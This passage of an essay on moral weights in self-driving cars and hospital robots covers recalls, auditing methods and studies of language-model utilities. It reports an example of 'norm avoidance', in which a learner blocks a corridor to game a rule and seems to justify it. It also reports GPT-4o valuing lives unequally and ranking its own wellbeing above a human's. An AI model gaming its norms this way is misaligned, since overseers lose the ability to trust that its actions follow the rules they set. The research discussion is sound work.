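| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Most of the benefit to other people came from limiting risk at all. Even the selfish car reduced their risk by 60 per cent or more, because a car that avoids collisions also protects the people it would have hit. The ethical version reduced their risk further at every limit. Li and Okhrin emphasise that the ethical version was also safer for the car itself than the selfish one, but this was true only at the two tighter limits.

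These differences are hard to attribute to ethics. At the tightest limit, the standard deviations of the risk to others were about as large as the averages. Each car's limit also applies to a different cost, and the ethical cost includes severe harms that are very unlikely, so a limit of 0.6 may be stricter for the ethical car. A fairer test would adjust the limits until both cars made equally good progress.

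In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The comparison versions tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another scene, EthicAR had the right of way but let another car merge in front. It made both choices to reduce risk, and although they look courteous, its cost function has no term for courtesy. It would not have had this reason to give way when doing so was polite but made nobody safer.

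### Whose view of the risk

An automated car may calculate that it can safely cut in front of a cyclist who does not know it is coming. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, therefore estimate the risk of each possible collision from both the car's perspective and the other road user's. Their planner can minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost counts only the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic cost counts only the risk from other people's, and the collective cost is the average of the two.

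In the two-path example, if each person's risk is taken to be the risk from their own side, the egoistic cost favours path A and the altruistic cost favours path B. The collective cost gives the passenger 50 per cent of the weight and favours A, at 0.03 against 0.035 for B. It would favour B if the passenger's share were below 40 per cent. Because the weighting can change which path is favoured, an even split is as much a moral choice as any other.

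Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 on a recorded stretch of US motorway. They ran each one seven times, varying the cost and how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk for little extra benefit to others.

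At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its path and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

Tolksdorf and colleagues chose this planner's moral weights themselves rather than having it learn them. They set the weight on risk, the even split and the levels of uncertainty, and used a trained network only to predict how vehicles would move. When its predictions were physically impossible, a simple formula replaced them. The other vehicles followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the simulations couldn't show whether human drivers would take advantage of a car that gives way.

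The published formula divides the total risk by the number of other road users but doesn't divide the penalty for straying from the planned route and speed. If 19 distant cars that pose no risk join a scene with one cyclist, the cyclist's risk counts a twentieth as much relative to that penalty as it did before. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, and a designer could miss it even after inspecting every weight in the planner.

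### Driving learned from people

Developers can also train a network to copy human drivers. In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict what a driver did from what the driver could see. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method doesn't infer what the driver wanted. In its 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, Tesla said that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving.

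Suppose that in 100 recordings of an empty junction with a stop sign, 60 drivers stop completely and 40 roll through at 1.5 metres per second. A network trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 0.6 metres per second, which none of the drivers chose. A network that learns the probability of each action could stop on 60 visits in 100 and roll through on the rest. Neither network contains a moral weight, a number that sets how much time saved would justify breaking the law. If somebody deletes the 40 clips of rolling stops, both networks will learn to stop, so the choice of clips largely sets the trade-off that a written weight would otherwise set.

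A network that learns by copying human drivers also picks up their common bad habits. Officials in Austin, Texas, counted thousands of illegal passes of stopped school buses in one school year, and School Bus Fleet (2026) reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. Recordings of every driver near those buses would include many illegal passes. Developers can filter the recordings, add written rules or train the network further with penalties, but outsiders usually can't tell which of these shaped a particular manoeuvre.

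### Rolling stops and assertive modes

The clearest case of a programmed trade-off is a feature that led Tesla to recall nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022. It let a test version of Full Self-Driving roll through all-way stops. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, with no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, among other conditions. Engineers had decided when saving a few seconds justified breaking the law. Tesla disabled the feature in a software update, which changed the full stop from a soft constraint to a hard one.

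Tesla also offered driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and told drivers that the Assertive profile might perform rolling stops. The recall removed the rolling stops but kept the profiles. In October 2025, after Tesla introduced a faster mode called Mad Max, NHTSA asked the company about it. The menu of modes is programmed, but it isn't publicly known how each mode changes what a trained network does. The modes let the driver choose part of the trade-off, although much of the added risk falls on people outside the car, who have no say in the choice.

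### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA found that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off, an incident that prompted the agency's investigation in October 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six such cases in the city since May. Austin's school district documented 19 more. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a student was still in the road in one of them.

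Waymo's recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), explains why its vehicles did not stay stopped for school buses. The company had designed them not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car waiting for a stopped bus could therefore determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The rule against holding up the bus had overridden the legal duty to wait, which protects the children.

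The cause is only partly known, because the report doesn't specify whether a written rule or a trained network determined that the car was in the way. The report also covers only software released from 20 August 2025, while Atlanta's count goes back to May, so its explanation may not apply to every case.

Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026). The company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*, 2025).

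On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing how much weight the car gives to courtesy would not have prevented this, because the car acted on a person's mistaken answer.

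In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the November 2025 update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

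Automated vehicles can breach physical constraints in a similar way. In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the cars could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. Waymo restricted its vehicles in bad weather and changed their maps the same day. It could keep cars away from roads with dangerous flooding, but it can't easily keep them away from school buses, although Austin's school district asked it to suspend service for about eight hours on school days.

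### Cases without a known cause

For several other cases, regulators have published the behaviour but no explanation:

- **Red lights.** In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) counts 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software failed to recognise traffic lights, which would be an error of perception rather than a trade-off.
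- **School zones.** NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), dated 9 October, opens a review of a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis. The evidence so far is three videos, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to investigate further. The speeding could come from a programmed tolerance, copied human habits or a missed sign.
- **Caution near a school.** In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby.

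The Santa Monica car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, according to Land Line. At 10 mph, it would have taken about 9 seconds longer to cover 100 metres. If it could slow by 7 metres per second every second, the lower speed would have cut its braking distance from about 4.1 metres to 1.4. A speed limit doesn't settle whether the shorter braking distance is worth 9 seconds of a passenger's time, and nothing public shows what weight, if any, Waymo's software gave to this trade-off.

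### What road records can show

Road records are good evidence of how often crashes happen and how severe they are. NPR reports Waymo's figures, which show that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injuries than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR also notes that independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. These findings are compatible with a serious fault around school buses, because a car can break the law many times without hitting anybody.

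Counts of violations are harder to interpret. Most of the school-bus violations came after the update, but Waymo's fleet was growing and more of the school year lay ahead, so the count doesn't prove that the update made matters worse. Human drivers, who do most of Austin's driving, also commit most of its violations. Comparing them fairly with Waymo's cars would require the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Counting violations can also be slow. When Tesla asked for more time in the red-light investigation, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026).

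Even a complete count would not reveal a moral weight. A car's software might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child if it drives past a school bus, when waiting would take 20 seconds. If it weighs time against risk and passes anyway, it treats hitting a child as less bad than a delay of 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. If it estimates the chance at one in a million, that upper limit rises to 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. A video of the manoeuvre would look the same in both cases. If the software had misread the bus's lights, the manoeuvre would not be evidence about the weight.

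Crash data can also fail to show why a vehicle acted as it did. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on in a fatal crash in New Jersey. That doesn't establish whether the software missed the sign or recognised it and failed to stop.

The public knows about Waymo's priority-vehicle feature because the company described it in a recall report. A company can only report a feature that its engineers know about. If a network had learned the same behavior from recordings of human drivers, there might be no line of code to cite, and the engineers would have to probe the trained network to find out what trade-off it was making.

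## Reading the moral weights out of a trained system

Someone who audits a trained robot can look for its trade-offs in its behaviour or in the numbers inside its network.

### Opaque weights and arbitrary weights

A moral weight is opaque if nobody can state it, and arbitrary if an equally good training run, wording or set of features would have produced a different weight. If an engineer types 30 into a reward function because it is a round number, the weight is arbitrary but readable. A network's weight is opaque but not arbitrary if the network trades sleep against distance at the same rate however often its developers retrain it, but nobody can say what the rate is.

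Suppose a hospital trains five robots on recordings of the nurse who walks 14 metres to avoid a 10-metre route past a sleeping patient. The training runs differ only in each network's random starting values. All five robots take the nurse's detour and pass the hospital's test. But her detour is only 4 metres longer, so the recordings show only that her weight is above 4 metres. When an auditor offers the robots longer detours, their weights prove to be 5, 6, 9, 14 and 40 metres.

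The weights are no longer opaque, because the auditor can state each robot's weight, but they are still arbitrary, because the recordings give no reason to prefer one robot over another. The average, 14.8 metres, would probably vary less between batches of robots, but the nurse's behaviour is no better evidence for it than for 5 or 40. To choose a weight, the hospital needs more evidence about what people want, or a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

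### Finding the switch point

An auditor can measure a moral weight without inspecting the robot's software. On the east ward, the direct route past a bed is 10 metres long. The auditor puts a dummy in the bed and tests the robot with longer and longer detours. If the robot takes detours of up to 16 metres but uses the direct route when the detour is longer, its weight for passing the bed is equivalent to 6 extra metres of travel.

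If a robot always makes the same choice in the same scene, an auditor can find its switch point by halving the range with each trial. Six trials narrow a range of 0 to 64 extra metres to one metre. If the robot's choices vary, the switch point is the length at which it takes the detour half the time. Finding that length takes many more trials, because even 20 trials at one length show how often the robot takes the detour only to within about 22 percentage points either way.

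The auditor then repeats the test on the west ward, where the direct route is 50 metres long.

| Ward | Direct route | Longest detour accepted | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 m | 16 m | 6 m |
| West | 50 m | 80 m | 30 m |

If the two patients are equally likely to wake, the robot has two weights for the same good, so there is no single weight for the auditor to read. The average, 18 metres, would predict the robot's behaviour wrongly on both wards.

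The robot may still follow a simple rule. On both wards it accepts detours up to 60 per cent longer than the direct route, perhaps because the nurses in its recordings judged detours relative to the length of the direct route. This rule is hard to defend because it makes a patient's sleep worth five times as much on a long ward as on a short one.

A single weight could still explain both switch points if the robot estimates a one-in-ten chance of waking the east patient and a one-in-two chance of waking the west patient. The weight would then be 60 metres per woken patient. The auditor can compare the two accounts on a third ward, with a direct route of 20 metres and a one-in-ten chance of waking someone. There the robot would accept detours of up to 32 metres under the percentage rule, but only up to 26 metres under the single weight.

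Switch points can also vary for a good reason. As in the corridor example, a robot that keeps disturbance under a fixed cap will show different weights in different buildings. An auditor who looked only for a weight would judge this robot inconsistent, although it applies the same limit everywhere.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar idea to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

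P(x over z) = Φ((μₓ − μ_z) / √(σₓ² + σ_z²)), with z standing for the other outcome

This is close to the formula in the Moral Machine voting system, but it also allows a model to be less consistent about some outcomes than others.

The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preference 92.0 per cent of the time on pairs not used to fit them. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3 per cent. GPT-4o's answers therefore have a good deal of structure, and larger models' answers generally had more than smaller models' did.

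To compare lives, they fitted a curve to the utility of each number *N* of lives from a given country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. In GPT-4o's utilities, roughly ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives ranked higher still. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that if someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it prefers one country's people, the answer may be no.

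The formula raises the same problem as the two wards, because the exchange rate depends on how many lives are at stake unless both countries' curves have the same slope *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then equals about ten American lives, and 100 Japanese lives equal about 1,000. If *a* were 1.2 for the United States, one Japanese life would equal about 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal about 315, or 3.2 each.

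### How far the answers can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such tests measure a property of the model. They studied surveys that compare a language model's values with those of particular cultures. These surveys don't measure exchange rates between lives, but they rely on similar questions. Answers can shift with a question's wording and format, so an apparent value may be an artefact of the test. They also examined whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture. They conclude that survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

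Mazeika and colleagues ran checks of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The average utilities correlated strongly across the versions, which is good evidence that the answers are more than noise.

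It is weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because small errors in utility change them a lot. If *a* is 0.3 for both countries, a gap of 0.69 in utility gives a rate of ten to one. A change of wording that widened the gap by 0.2 would raise the rate to about 19, and one that narrowed it by the same amount would lower the rate to about 5. But if utilities typically differ by about 1, random shifts of 0.2 would still leave a correlation of around 0.98 between the original and shifted utilities, so the ranking of outcomes deserves more confidence than the exchange rates.

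The order of the options also affects some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Raising the sum to $10,000 or lowering it to $1,000 made the order irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference by always picking the first option, and they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities predict held-out answers better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it means an auditor would find a wide range of values in which the order decides the choice, instead of a single switch point. Within that range, a delivery robot might pass a patient's bed or avoid it depending on which route its planner listed first.

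The test also did not let the models reason before answering. A model that reasoned first might treat lives more equally. An auditor would then have two sets of weights to report, and a robot might act on either one, depending on how much time it had.

The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't assume its exchange rates apply to a robot built on a 2026 model. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applies a similar method to newer models. This informal rerun is a reason to investigate further, but a manufacturer would need to test the model it uses.

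Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities, even when different companies trained them. This bears directly on whether the weights are arbitrary, because a developer who switched from one large model to another might get similar ones. The researchers suspect that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. A broad resemblance across 500 outcomes could still hide large differences in particular exchange rates, for the reason given above.

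### What this means for a robot

If a robot uses a language model to choose between written plans, the model's preferences can affect the robot's behaviour fairly directly. For example, if the choice is between delivering a blanket to one patient and water to another, any bias towards one of them would determine who waits.

The link between measured preferences and actions is weaker when a network turns camera images straight into movements. Even in text, the models did not always act on their measured preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time. Training on robot movements could weaken the link further. The switch-point test avoids this problem because it measures where the robot goes.

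Developers can also try to replace the weights. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger language model played six people, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the new weights were based on simulated answers rather than those of real citizens. The retrained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In open-ended questions, however, the model usually did not name its highest-utility option. It did so 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent after.

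### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its outputs. A common tool is the linear probe, which predicts something from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a language model's internal response to its description. In small models the probes did little better than chance. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers.

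A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. This matters for vision-language-action models, which auditors can probe in the same way. A probe might find a preference for quiet in the part of the network that first learned from text, even if later training on movements had stopped that preference from affecting how the robot drives.

If a probe can tell from a robot's internal numbers whether a patient in view is asleep, the robot's failure to avoid a sleeping patient is probably not an error of perception. To find the weight, the auditor could suppress the internal signal that the patient is asleep and repeat the switch-point test on the east ward. If the longest detour the robot accepts falls from 16 metres to 10, the signal accounts for all 6 metres. If it stays at 16, the robot is avoiding something else, such as the bed.

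Some robots have a learned reward function that auditors can inspect separately. The auditors can use it to score three versions of a trip and compare the totals. Suppose an ordinary trip scores −4, the same trip with one woken patient scores −34, and a trip that takes a minute longer scores −5. Waking the patient lowers the score by 30 points and an extra minute lowers it by 1, so the weight of waking a patient is 30 minutes of delay. Auditors need to divide one difference by the other because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. If the learner had doubled every score, the differences would be 60 and 2, and the weight would still be 30.

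The auditor should compare whole trips with the same start and end, since different reward functions can score individual steps differently while producing the same behaviour. The three trips must also resemble those in the training data, because a neural network will score a scene unlike any it has learned from, but that score may be meaningless. The robot's policy may not have learned to maximise the reward well, so the auditor also needs to check the weight against what the robot does.

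### Explanations and justifications

Suppose *w* is 50 and the robot takes the service corridor. If a manager asks why, an engineer could answer that the corridor scored −7 and the ward −9. This is an explanation, because it describes how the choice arose. A nurse might answer that someone was asleep and the towels could wait, which is a justification because it gives a reason the choice was acceptable. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey of the field that makes much the same distinction and adds that a justification need not describe how the decision was made.

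A robot's action can be justified even when the explanation for it is poor. The robot that learned to avoid rooms 4 and 9 took the right route on the night of the recordings, and the open doors justified that route, but the robot chose it because of the room numbers. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar point with someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is right, but the donor has not responded to the reason that makes it right. When different doors are open, the robot will still avoid rooms 4 and 9, and its route may be wrong.

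Justifications can also have more than one level. Going round was right because the patient was asleep, but explaining why a patient's sleep matters requires a moral theory, which might be based on health or on respect for persons. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people who disagree about the theory can still agree on the particular case. A hospital could therefore agree on a list of reasons for its robots without settling a dispute in moral philosophy.

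Asking a language model to explain the robot's route afterwards wouldn't be enough, because it could produce a fluent justification for either route. Baum and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own proposal. If someone reconstructs the arguments behind a learned system's decision from the outside, the result may be a rationalisation rather than the real reasons.

### Robots that reason with explicit norms

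Baum and colleagues would avoid this by having the robot decide through arguments and store them to explain its decisions later. Their hospital robot can't tell what a call is about until it reaches the patient, so it considers each possibility. An emergency would be a reason to answer the call, while a trivial request would be a reason to recharge if the battery is low. The strength of each reason depends on how probable the case is and how important the principle is.

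The robot needs moral weights again when it adds up these reasons. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the patient needs resuscitation and an 80 per cent chance that he wants water. The recharging principle has an importance of 1, the rescue principle has an importance of *r*, and the robot multiplies each by its probability. It answers the call if 0.2*r* is greater than 0.8, which means *r* must be greater than 4. Ranking rescue above recharging requires only that *r* be greater than 1, so the ranking doesn't settle what the robot does. It would recharge if *r* were 3 and go to the patient if *r* were 5. Baum and colleagues let the designers choose *r*. The designers could even make it infinite, so that the slightest chance of an emergency would be decisive, but people can at least read the number and dispute it.

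Dargasz's bridge robot learns its rules from a moral judge's feedback. Separate components then carry out the obligations that follow from those rules. A filter on the robot's actions can enforce the ban on pushing people off the bridge, while a trained network can learn how to perform the rescue. In early tests, Dargasz compared the design with a multi-objective learner, and she says the comparison further showed that the design is promising.

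The rules are easy to read, which makes them easy to disagree with. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, if it has learned that rescue takes priority. Many people would object, particularly because the person it pushes could also drown. A hospital could quickly find and change that priority in the rules. If the same priority were spread across a network's parameters, the hospital might discover it only when someone fell into the water and the robot acted on it.

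The design gives up some flexibility in return. Like the earlier learners, it depends on people to supply the relevant features. It also gives the same verdict in any two situations with the same listed facts, even if a person would see an important difference between them.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, combines explicit norms with trial-and-error learning. The learner plays Pinocchio, and a set of advisers plays Jiminy Cricket. Each adviser represents a stakeholder and has arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. For example, a ban on stopping in the road might have exceptions, which further facts might cancel. The advisers' reasoning determines whether the learner has broken a norm, and the learner adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Alcaraz tested the system in simulated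 taxi worlds, tracking reward and norm violations during training.

People often can't list every exception in advance, so the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. This makes the system more practical but reintroduces some arbitrariness, because different examples could produce different exceptions.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which a learner games its norms instead of following them. Suppose a hospital bans its robot from the ward at night unless the service corridor is blocked. A robot that gets a higher reward for fast deliveries could learn to block the corridor with a trolley. It would then drive through the ward without breaking the rule, and its stored arguments would appear to justify doing so. An auditor who checked only for violations would miss this behavior. Alcaraz proposes and tests ways to prevent it.

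Another option is to leave the final choice to a person. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes software that works out the possible solutions to an ethical conflict and what each one overrides. The researchers deliberately put weights only on the facts of the case, not on the principles, and the user decides how serious a violation to accept.

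Suppose the urgency of a delivery has a weight of 8 and the lightness of a patient's sleep a weight of 5. Going through the ward overrides the objection about sleep, for a penalty of 5, while going around it overrides the objection about urgency, for a penalty of 8. These penalties can be compared only if urgency and sleep are on the same scale, so whoever sets the scales has already done some of the moral weighing.

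The method of combining costs also matters. In the version that Baldi and colleagues implemented, the cost of a solution is the largest weight it overrides, not the sum. Overriding the sleep of six patients therefore has a cost of 5, the same as overriding the sleep of one. Their framework permits other methods, and a hospital would probably want one of them. The hospital would also need someone available at night to answer the robot's questions.

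### Whether people are any easier to read

Human moral judgment is also partly opaque. The nurse who takes the detour probably couldn't say whether the weight she applied was 6 metres or 60, and the reason she gives afterwards may be a rationalisation. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the order of options affects people's answers in experiments too. Knoks and Slavkovik note that people will accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but less readily from a machine, which can look like a double standard.

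A hospital could judge how much variation in a robot's switch point matters by auditing its staff as well. It might give 20 nurses the same series of imaginary detours twice, a month apart. If a typical nurse's switch point moved by 10 metres, the hospital could not reasonably reject a robot whose switch point varied by the same amount. It also could not reasonably require the robot's makers to state an exact weight if none of the nurses could state theirs.

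The comparison works less well for a whole fleet. If the nurses' weights range from 2 to 40 metres, a patient on the ward for a week will meet several of them, and the careless ones will affect only some of his nights. Twenty robots with the same software have the same weight. If it is 2 metres, they will pass his bed every night, and robots of that model in other hospitals will do the same to patients there.

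People can also correct one another in ways that don't yet work reliably with networks. A ward sister who tells a nurse to keep away from sleeping patients can expect her to do the same for a patient who is praying or crying. Retraining a robot on sleeping patients might not change how it behaves around praying or crying ones, or might change some unrelated behaviour.

Robots do have a big advantage over people as audit subjects, because an auditor can reset a robot's memory after every trial, change one detail of the scene at a time and finish the tests before the robot meets a patient. A nurse who had to walk past the same bed 200 times would get tired, guess the purpose of the exercise and start giving the answers she thought the hospital wanted.
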